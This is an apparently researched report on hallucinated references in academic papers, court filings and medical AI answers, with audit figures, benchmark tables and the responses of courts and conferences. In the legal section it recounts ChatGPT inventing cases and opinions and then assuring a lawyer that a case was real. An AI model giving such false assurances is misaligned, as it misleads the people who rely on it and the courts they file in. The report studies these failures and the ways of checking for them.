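Counting the flags in each paper can make a weak checker more useful. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. A program flagged cited titles that had no close match in its databases. The researchers checked the 2,950 flagged papers by hand and confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295 of them (10%).

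| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |

An editor with little time could start with the 168 papers that had three or more flags, more than half of which had a confirmed problem. But checking only those would miss the two thirds of affected papers that had just one or two flags. The number of papers with confirmed problems rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

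*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, had a similarly low yield. It examined 464 candidates and confirmed 30 hallucinated references, or 6.5%. One credited a nonexistent 2023 paper to four prominent researchers in the field and gave a starting page on which no paper begins. The audit counted only provably wrong references, so some of the other 434 may also be fake.

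### How conferences and arXiv responded

Machine learning conferences have had to set policies while the checkers were still unreliable. After the NeurIPS conference of December 2025, the company GPTZero searched the 4,841 accepted papers and found 53 with fabricated references, about 1.1%. The NeurIPS board replied that the use of language models in papers was "rapidly evolving" and that it was monitoring developments. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes and criticizes this statement, and asks whether NeurIPS should retract the affected papers, let the authors correct them, or reject similar ones in future.

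ICLR, another machine learning conference, had already taken a harder line in November 2025, when it announced that hallucinated references violated its code of ethics and that it would reject without review any paper that contained them. It ran an automatic checker on the submissions for its 2026 conference, but ICLR (2026) later reported that the checker had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references to foreign-language papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs, the senior reviewers, therefore examined the flags, and the program chairs then checked them all again. At least three people reviewed every flagged paper before any rejection, and authors could appeal.

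The ACL conference also rejected papers for hallucinated references. According to Badalova and Mayr, final checks had found citations of nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers. The conference chairs argued that ACL authors are responsible for everything in a manuscript, and that a fabricated citation compromises the whole document. They later added that affected papers would have to go through normal resubmission.

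EMNLP's penalties may go further, since a paper with one unverifiable reference may be rejected and its authors may be barred from submitting to the conference in 2026 and 2027. GPTZero, which supplies the checker, announced that it would test every reference in every submission and that senior program committee members would check the references it flagged. arXiv has also become stricter. Badalova and Mayr cite a 2026 news report in *Nature* whose headline says that researchers who use hallucinated references face a ban from the site.

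Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because an author may have copied a faulty entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model. They would prefer that authors run a checker before submission. The blog post *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* quotes a colleague who considers hallucinated references "very much typos" that don't change a paper's conclusions. That may be true of a reference added for show, but not of one that an argument depends on, and a checker that compares titles and authors can't tell them apart.

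### Does a real paper with wrong details count?

Conferences don't agree on what a hallucinated reference is. Kim and colleagues report that the machine learning conference ICML told its area chairs in 2026 to count a reference as hallucinated only if they could find no document with a similar title. A wrong venue, a swapped author list or a few missing authors didn't count. ICLR's definition also covered references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", and ACL's statement gave no definition.

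Researchers differ just as much. Zhao and colleagues count only nonexistent titles. Sakai and colleagues also count a reference if a similar paper exists but at least two key details are wrong. CiteAudit can count a reference with just one inconsistent field, although it allows for differences between a preprint and its published version.

The case for a narrow definition is that people got details wrong long before language models existed. Many apparent mistakes are also legitimate differences, because a paper's title, authors and year can change between preprint and publication. Supporters of a broad definition can reply that a wrong author list credits the wrong people, and that several wrong details in a reference suggest nobody opened the paper.

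Which checker scores best depends on whether flagging a faulty reference to a real work counts as correct. Kim and colleagues identified four HALLMARK error types in which the cited work exists, and rescored the tools with flags on those references counted as mistakes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the two-stage system fell from 0.941 to 0.668. The simpler bibtex-updater fell only from 0.738 to 0.688 and now scored highest, because it had flagged fewer of those references.

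Even this test understates the disagreement. Under the benchmark's construction rules, at least five more types keep a real paper's title but have a dead DOI, an invented venue, placeholder authors, a future year or another paper's authors. ICML's title rule would excuse most or all of these too.

A narrow definition also matches what checkers do best, which is catching wholly invented references. In the physics test by Khajavi and colleagues, the F1 score was 98.3 for wholly fabricated references and 81.7 for real papers with wrong details. In HALLMARK, bibtex-updater caught every wholly invented reference but only 45% of references with the wrong venue.

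## Law: cases that do not exist, and real cases that say something else

A lawyer who cites a case is asking a judge to follow it, so a legal citation has to meet four conditions. The decision must exist. Its holding (the rule the court applied to reach its result) must be what the lawyer claims. The court must have authority on the point. And the decision must still be good law, meaning no later court or legislature has undone it.

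### What a lookup and a citator can test

In July 2026 a Delaware judge cited the 2023 decision in *Mata v. Avianca* for the statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The citation was 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 461 (S.D.N.Y. 2023), which means that the opinion starts on page 443 of volume 678 of the Federal Supplement's third series and the quoted words are on page 461. "S.D.N.Y." refers to the federal trial court in Manhattan. That court's decisions can persuade a Delaware judge but can't bind one, as a decision of Delaware's own supreme court would.

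The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free tool called Citation Lookup. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the tool looks up one citation at a time and takes the reader to the case. A version for programmers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the project's database and flags those it can't find.

An invented citation can still lead to a real page. One of the fake cases in *Mata*, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", was cited as 925 F.3d 1339, a page inside an unrelated opinion. As with ISBNs, a lookup therefore has to compare the case name too.

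A citator records what later courts did with a decision. The best-known ones, Shepard's and KeyCite, belong to the publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which charge for them. A citator gives each later opinion that cites the decision a label such as followed, distinguished, criticized or overruled. A court may overrule a decision on one point and leave the rest intact, so the labels need interpreting. A citator can also miss a new statute that no court has yet applied. The Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on a set of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer experts helped label.

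| Condition | Citation lookup | Citator |
|---|---|---|
| The decision exists | Yes, if the database holds it | Yes, if the publisher covers it |
| It holds what the brief claims | No | No |
| The court has authority on the point | Identifies the court only | Identifies the court only |
| It is still good law | No | Usually |

Only a careful reading of the opinion can test the second condition. Hicks adds a type of failure that neither tool can detect. When the legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

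### From one brief to 2,334 cases

In *Mata*, a passenger sued the airline Avianca over an injured knee. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline couldn't find the cases, the lawyers filed what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers $5,000, finding bad faith partly because they had defended the cases after the airline said it couldn't find them.

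Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since April 2025. It contained 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The figures for the first three quarters of 2026 are 462, 435 and 376. The fourth-quarter figure is 117 so far, but it covers less than eight weeks and will probably grow, because people often report decisions to Charlotin late. He credits the decline mainly to better models and tools, and considers the total small.

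The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and most that courts ignored. It also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Of the 50 newest entries in a copy from January 2026, 47 involved at least one fabricated case. Charlotin recorded false quotations or misrepresented sources in 24 of the 50, and citations to overturned decisions in only two. A judge can establish in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but showing that a brief distorts a real one takes much longer. The falling total is therefore good evidence that lawyers file fewer invented cases, but only weak evidence about how often they misstate real ones.

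Most of the people in the database were representing themselves, but more than 800 of the decisions involve licensed lawyers. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, including 18 that involved ChatGPT and six that involved Westlaw's tools, so paying for a specialist product did not always prevent the problem.

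The figures for small firms should be compared with those firms' share of the profession, which Pfefferkorn doesn't do. Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if their lawyers were as careful as everyone else's. Large firms may also have more staff to catch a bad citation before filing.

### *Leiske v. Kidd*: the quotation marks removed

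In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware dispute over advance payment of legal fees, a false statement of law survived a correction. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) described how this happened in a letter to the lawyers on 1 July.

On 22 January the plaintiffs filed a brief. Five days later the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using a generative AI tool to revise the text without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected brief. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements. When the defendants objected, the lawyer insisted that the cited authorities "are real" and supported the arguments.

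The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 Delaware decision, for the principle that fiduciaries almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. A fiduciary, such as a company director, has a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit, and Will did not find the principle in it.

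A lookup would have confirmed that *Perconti* was a real case, both before and after the correction. A citator could have shown how later courts treated the decision, but that has no bearing on a principle the decision never contained. While the quotation marks were there, a program could also have searched the opinion for the exact words quoted and found them missing. Once the quotation marks were removed, someone had to read the opinion to find the error.

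According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, a search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. A junior lawyer and a paralegal were responsible for checking the citations.

Other courts have seen the same kind of error. In July 2025, federal judge Behm (2025) imposed sanctions in *Seither Cherry Quad v. Oakland Automation* for citing real cases with fabricated quotations or explanatory notes. In Oregon, the appeals court in *Williams v. Honl* (2026) struck a brief that had falsely attributed propositions of law to existing cases. In the California appeal *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, according to the law firm WSHB. Most of the cases existed, so a lookup would have flagged only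 a few.

Opposing lawyers noticed the errors in *Mata* and *Leiske* because they had a reason to check. Courts don't get this help when only one party files papers or when neither side has a lawyer.

### Testing legal research tools

*Large Legal Fictions*, by Matthew Dahl and colleagues (2024), was the first large test of general chatbots on American case law. The test covered models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and used specific questions about federal court cases. Hallucination rates were roughly 58% to 82%, according to *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026). These models had no search tool, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The models also often accepted false assumptions in the questions, and later tests have found the same weakness in newer systems.

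Legal publishers offered retrieval as the remedy, and some advertised products that would avoid or eliminate hallucinations. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?*, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. They put 202 questions to three commercial tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They also tested GPT-4 without retrieval. The questions were of four types:

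- **General research:** what the law is on some subject, or what a case held.
- **Jurisdiction or time:** questions whose answer differs between places or has recently changed.
- **False premise:** questions that assume something untrue about the law.
- **Factual recall:** simple details, such as the date or author of an opinion.

People graded each answer for correctness and for grounding, or whether its citations supported it. If the legal deadline for returning a deposit is 14 days, an answer of "30 days" is wrong, and an answer of "14 days" that cites *Marlow*, the invented opinion about a leaking roof, is correct but misgrounded. Magesh and colleagues counted both as hallucinations because a lawyer who filed either one would mislead the court. If the tool answered "14 days" without a source or declined to answer, they called the response incomplete.

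Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17%, but more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's responses were incomplete. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43%, so retrieval helped but did not come close to eliminating the problem. The most common failure was misgrounding, in which the tool cited a real source that did not support its answer.

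The choice of products caused a dispute. The first version of the preprint covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law is a library of guides and templates and was never meant for general case-law research, while the researchers replied that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw product. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool had a higher hallucination rate than Ask Practical Law AI. The company responded that the tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests. LexisNexis said it had promised only that linked citations would lead to real documents, but the study's main finding was about whether cited documents supported the tools' answers.

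Part of the disagreement is over the mix of questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately included difficult types of question, so their rates don't show how often a lawyer's ordinary searches go wrong. But a publisher's internal test is hard to evaluate when nobody outside the company can see the questions or the grading.

In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published an independent comparison of ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on about 200 American legal research questions. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, while a group of lawyers scored 69% on the same questions. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the comparison doesn't settle the earlier dispute. Newer general models with web search still have trouble with case law. In HalluHard, about a third of their cited legal claims failed.

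### The Luxembourg study

Das and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, built a benchmark called ClaimRAG-LAW to locate errors more precisely. A program generated question-and-answer pairs from two bodies of law, and a legal expert reviewed them. Of the 317 pairs, 149 are in English and concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The other 168 are in French and concern Luxembourg's civil code.

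*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) reports results for eight systems, each combining one of two search methods, BM25 (keywords) or E5 (embeddings), with one of four models. The search supplied ten passages of 600 tokens for each question, and an automatic checker then split the answer into claims and tested them. All four models are old, and the one listed as GPT-4 appears in the benchmark paper as GPT-4o.

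| System | GDPR: claims per answer | GDPR: claims unsupported | GDPR: answers affected | Civil code: claims per answer | Civil code: claims unsupported | Civil code: answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 6.1 | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 6.4 | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 6.9 | 4.1% | 15.5% |
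| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 5.7 | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.0 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 4.3 | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 6.2 | 4.9% | 22.0% |

The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%, while the share of unsupported claims never exceeded 18%. The two sets of figures are consistent, because a long answer has more chances to contain an error. GPT-5 with BM25 made about 2,670 claims in its 149 GDPR answers. Only 51 were unsupported, but they were spread over 30 answers, or 20.1% of the total. (Dividing 51 by 2,670 gives 1.9%. The 1.5% in the table is lower because it averages the rates of individual answers, so a long answer counts no more than a short one.)

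If errors were independent and occurred in 1.5% of claims, about 24% of these answers would have contained at least one error, which is close to the actual figure. For Llama with BM25 on the civil code, the same calculation predicts 70%, well above the actual 46%, because its errors were concentrated in fewer answers, averaging two per faulty answer. A lawyer who finds one error in an answer from the Llama system should therefore expect another, whereas half of GPT-5's faulty GDPR answers contained only one bad claim.

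Neither BM25 nor E5 was consistently the better search method. Switching from BM25 to E5 lowered the share of affected GDPR answers from 30.9% to 20.1% for GPT-4, but raised it from 20.1% to 36.2% for GPT-5. The French civil code was harder to search than the GDPR. With Llama, the passages that BM25 found contained 83% of the claims in the reference answers on the GDPR, but only 65% of those on the civil code. Poor passages seem to have hurt the small models much more than GPT-5.

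The low rates of hallucinated claims depend partly on a narrow definition. In the benchmark paper, a claim is a hallucination only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. For GPT-4 with BM25 on the GDPR, 54% of claims matched the reference answer, 43% were supported only by the retrieved passages, and 3% had no support in either. Many of the claims in the 43% were probably accurate extra details, but some may have applied a real article of the GDPR to a question it doesn't govern. Magesh and colleagues would have counted an answer with that error as misgrounded, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Luxembourg ones.

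Das and colleagues also report stricter rates that count only contradicted claims. The ordinary rates include contradictions too, so the strict rates should never exceed them, but they sometimes do. For example, GPT-5 with BM25 has an ordinary rate of 1.2% on the civil code and a strict rate of 6.1%. The two measures must use different comparisons, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the strict rates are a poor guide to how many errors were contradictions.

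### Questions with a false premise

One question asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, so a good answer has to reject the premise. A system that searches for "assessments", "safeguards" and "registry" will find passages about each, and the model can easily combine them into a procedure that doesn't exist, though each sentence may have a source.

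ClaimRAG-LAW has only 13 questions of this type, too few for firm conclusions, so an outside legal expert wrote 142 new questions, many with a false premise. Das and colleagues tested six of the systems on them. The table shows the share of answers with an unsupported claim.

| System | GDPR: general research | GDPR: false premise | Civil code: general research | Civil code: false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
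| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 34.4% | 53.9% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 21.9% | 23.1% | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 15.6% | 30.8% | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1% | 30.8% | 19.2% | 54.8% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 0.0% | 11.5% | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 15.6% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 38.7% |

The rate was higher for false-premise questions in ten of the twelve comparisons. Averaged over the six systems, it rose from about 19% to 29% on the GDPR and from 19% to 31% on the civil code. With 26 false-premise questions on the GDPR, each answer shifts a system's rate by almost four points, so the averages are more reliable than any single row.

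Das and colleagues conclude that the expert's questions confirm the benchmark's pattern. They do for Llama, which did badly on both, but not for GPT-5. GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest rate on the benchmark's civil code questions, at 8.3% of answers, but its rate on the expert's questions was 33.8%, and both GPT-4 systems did much better. A program wrote the benchmark's questions from the text of the law, which probably made the right passage easier to find than it is for questions people write. A law firm choosing a tool would learn more from testing it on a few dozen of the firm's own old queries than from the benchmark.

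The wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. With BM25, Llama made an unsupported claim in 26% of its answers to the benchmark's expert-style questions on the civil code and in 80% of its answers to questions in the style of ordinary citizens. GPT-5 with BM25 showed the reverse pattern, at 12% for expert-style questions and 3% for citizen-style ones. Ordinary citizens, who are the least able to spot an error, can therefore face a much higher risk if they use a weak model.

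### Right answers for wrong reasons

A lawyer needs the reasoning as well as the result, because the other side will attack the reasoning. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 3,414 problems in Chinese law. The agents could search legal sources and work in several steps. A judge model checked the whole record of each attempt for 27 kinds of error. Nineteen were legal errors, such as leaving out an exception, confusing the rank of two sources or giving the wrong deadline. The other eight were process errors, such as misreading a search result.

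The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error in 89% of attempts. On average, 68% of correct answers to objective questions had a legal error in their reasoning, which grading only the final answer would have missed.

Such agents would do better on ordinary work than either figure implies. Zhou and colleagues used an objective question from an existing collection only if six other models had each failed it four times in a row. The judge also checked for 27 kinds of error, which gave it many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged each kind 5% of the time, independently, it would report at least one error in 75% of flawless attempts. But a 5% rate of false flags can't explain all the errors it reported, because it flagged about 28% of the legal error types for Gemini's attempts.

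Errors also tended to occur together. Agents that confused the rank of legal sources mixed up competing legal doctrines seven times as often as expected by chance. If a draft ranks a local regulation above a national statute, there is therefore good reason to reread its account of the doctrine.

### How courts have responded

American courts have mostly applied rules that existed before language models. Under Delaware's Rule 11, which resembles the federal one, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions "are warranted by existing law". Will held in *Leiske* that lawyers cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal, let alone a program. The rule also makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. Will therefore ordered both the lawyer and the firm to show why they should not face sanctions.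 The lawyer had to explain who entered the prompts, which tools were used to verify the citations, and why the false propositions remained in the corrected brief. The firm had to set out its policies on generative AI, how it communicated them, and its safeguards for future filings.

Some judges have added verification rules. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Pfefferkorn suggests that every court might need such a declaration from every lawyer, along with compulsory training, but expects some lawyers to sign it and file a flawed brief anyway. A declaration offers little protection in a case like *Leiske*, where the lawyer had already assured the judge that the authorities supported the arguments.

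Penalties vary widely. Of the 50 newest entries in the January 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 21 ended in a warning and only three list a sum of money. Appeals courts have been harsher towards lawyers. The California court in *Noland* imposed a $10,000 sanction, ordered that its opinion be served on the client and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* (2025). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over fictitious citations and holdings in three filings.

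The Arizona Court of Appeals ruled that it can punish people for filing hallucinated citations even if they didn't mean to mislead anyone, News From The States reports. The court reasoned that excusing honest mistakes would reward people for not checking. The ruling also applies to people without lawyers, who may be unable to afford a citator or may not be trained to read a court opinion.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* in June 2025, the High Court in England warned that lawyers who put false citations before a court could face regulatory discipline, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It also held that guidance to lawyers was not enough by itself, and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps.

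The problem has continued in the UK, where Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 confirmed or suspected cases by October 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases with AI problems in judgments from England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). These include police misuse of AI as well as false citations, so they aren't a subset of Lee's count.

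In one of the 2026 cases, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. A *Guardian* report, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), traced the reference to an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Requiring lawyers to open every case they cite would have caught the error, but requiring them to disclose their use of AI probably would not, because the prosecutor may never have chosen to use a language model.

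### Fake cases in real opinions

A judge who punishes a lawyer for an invented case usually names the case, and this creates a new problem for anyone who later checks it. The contamination can happen in four steps:

1. A lawyer files a brief that cites a nonexistent decision.
2. The judge's opinion quotes the citation to explain what was wrong with it.
3. A legal publisher adds the opinion to its database, and software extracts the citations in it, including the fake one.
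4. A search for the invented name now returns a result from a real court.

A person who opens that result will see the judge's explanation, but a program that counts any match as proof that the case exists will miss it. Retrieval systems also split opinions into passages, so a search may fetch the passage that describes the invented holding without the next one, where the judge explains that ChatGPT made it up.

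A fake case is more dangerous once a judge has accepted it, because the ruling presents it as good law and can mislead later readers more easily than a sanctions opinion. In Georgia, a trial judge signed a divorce order that relied on nonexistent decisions, and the state's appeals court threw the order out in 2025. A New York appeals court found nonexistent cases in a motion that had succeeded, and at least 23 fabricated cases across that party's five filings in the appeal, according to an opinion reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In July 2025, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings with errors that they later attributed to staff members' use of AI.

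Commercial databases only partly protect against false citations. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. The court denied sanctions in January 2026 because it attributed the error to the lawyer's reliance on Bloomberg Law, a paid research service. Charlotin's entry does not give a cause for the service's mistake, so it may or may not be contamination from an earlier document.

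A lookup can avoid mistaking an invented citation for a real case by accepting a case only if the database holds the decision itself, with a court, a date and a text, and not just other documents that mention its name. Google Scholar requires the same precaution, because it has entries for papers that exist only in other papers' reference lists. Courts could help by marking each invented citation as nonexistent where it appears, so that the warning is included when software copies the passage.

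## Medicine: codes, guidelines and retracted evidence

Medicine has more complete registries than law, largely because insurers pay only for services that carry a code from an official list. American hospitals use ICD-10-CM for diagnoses and CPT (Current Procedural Terminology) for procedures. RxNorm assigns standard names and numbers to drugs, ClinicalTrials.gov assigns numbers to clinical trials, and PubMed assigns them to biomedical papers.

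A lookup in an official code list almost never flags a genuine code, but the lists contain so many codes that a wrong one is often valid. ICD-10 has more than 74,000 codes, according to *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*. For example, E11.9 means type 2 diabetes without complications and E10.9 means type 1, so a model that writes E10.9 for a patient with type 2 diabetes has given a valid code for the wrong condition. Diagnosis codes also have no check digit to expose the error.

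PubMed assigns its numbers roughly in sequence, so most invented numbers below the latest one lead to a real paper. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a test of leading models on 36 scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases. GPT-4.1 gave only two different PubMed numbers, and both belonged to papers in unrelated fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave authors and years instead. One of its references, "Wolfe et al., 2016", matches more than 600 PubMed entries, and a reader would need two to five minutes per claim to identify the intended paper.

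### Asking models for billing codes

For *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues collected the codes that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used in a year. In December 2023 they gave several models each code's official description and asked for the code. The last two columns of the table break down the incorrect ICD-10-CM codes.

| Model | ICD-10-CM: exact match | CPT: exact match | Wrong codes that exist | Wrong codes that don't exist |
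|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.9% | 49.8% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.2% | 31.9% | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 4.8% | 11.4% | 62.6% | 37.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.5% | 2.6% | 69.7% | 30.3% |

A lookup would therefore have caught fewer than one in five of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM diagnosis codes. It would have caught 6.1% of the wrong CPT codes and 2.9% of the wrong codes for ICD-9-CM, the older diagnosis list. Some real ICD codes are too vague for billing, and the federal Medicare agency publishes a list of the acceptable ones. Checking against that list would have raised the detection rate for ICD-10-CM to 31.2%.

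A high share of real codes isn't a sign of accuracy either. GPT-3.5's wrong codes were slightly more likely to be real than GPT-4's, although GPT-3.5 was right only about half as often. It tended to reuse the same codes, repeating each one an average of 94 times among its ICD-10-CM errors. For nearly all the models, the most repeated CPT code was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins.

The exact-match rates understate how well the models would do in a hospital. Some mismatches are harmless. Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) gives the example of GPT-4 answering "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction" with the code for "nodular prostate". The rates also give a code used once a year the same weight as one used daily. In a sample of 200 codes weighted by use, GPT-4 got 75.5% of ICD-10-CM codes and 83.5% of CPT codes exactly right. Common codes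 probably appear more often in training data.

These models are long out of date, and they were answering from memory. The task didn't need a language model, because the descriptions came from the registry and a plain text search would have found every code. In *Large Language Models Are Good Medical Coders, If Provided With Tools* (2024), Keith Kwan tested a system that retrieved candidate codes and had a language model choose among them. It coded all 100 short diagnoses in a test set correctly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo alone coded six correctly.

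Coding a patient's record is harder, because the record seldom uses the official wording and the coder has to decide which facts count. *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* compares GPT models with people at assigning German procedure codes to operations for meningioma, a brain tumor. The models' most common error was adding a code for cranioplasty, a repair of the skull, apparently because the reports described in detail how the surgeon put the patient's own bone back. A lookup would not catch the error, because the code exists, but an insurer's reviewer could challenge the bill. Professional coders clearly outperformed the models, but surgeons did not when judged against the best possible coding rather than adequate coding.

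Newer models' results depend heavily on how tidy the records are. In a March 2026 study of radiology reports, *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, a fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 88.6% on the full test set and 70.3% on a harder sample of real reports. The best general model given a few examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 58.2% on the harder sample. GPT-5 scored 89.5%, but on a simplified set. Earlier studies put human coders' error rate as high as 20%, so they are an imperfect standard.

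### Whether the cited sources support medical answers

A correct code or PubMed number only identifies something. To check the contents of cited sources, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built SourceCheckup, a program that compares the statements in a medical answer with the sources the model cited for them. They ran it on seven models' answers to 800 medical questions, and doctors' independent assessments supported its results.

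Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

GPT-4o is an old model, but later tests have found the same weakness. In HalluHard, between 29% and 49% of medical claims failed even with web search. *Verifiable by Construction* cites VERICITE, a 2026 test of medical question-answering in which sources fully backed only a minority of the cited claims.

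*Verifiable by Construction* gave 14 models an easier task. They answered 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with the relevant sections already retrieved, and had to back each claim with a word-for-word quote. Software checked that each quote was in the guideline, and a judge model decided whether it supported the whole claim. The judge agreed well with two human annotators, both members of the research team (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

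The last column below counts quoted claims that went beyond the quote by making a recommendation stronger, applying it to more patients, or presenting an association as a cause.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims the quote fully supports | Quoted claims that overstate the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 7.2% |
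| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 8.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 11.3% |

Most of the shortfall came from details missing from the quotes. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quote included the drug, dose and purpose, but not when to start. A longer quote would usually have fixed the problem. Telling the models to quote support for every point helped most of them somewhat.

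Overstatements are rarer but more dangerous. If a guideline says doctors "may consider" a drug and the answer says they "should prescribe" it, a longer quote doesn't make the answer right. A doctor who sees a genuine quote from the right guideline may not notice that the answer's wording is stronger.

### Tools built for doctors

Many American doctors now use specialized tools that answer clinical questions with references. The best known is OpenEvidence. According to the review *OpenEvidence*, founder Daniel Nadler says the company trained it only on material it may legally use, at first free government sources and later licensed journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

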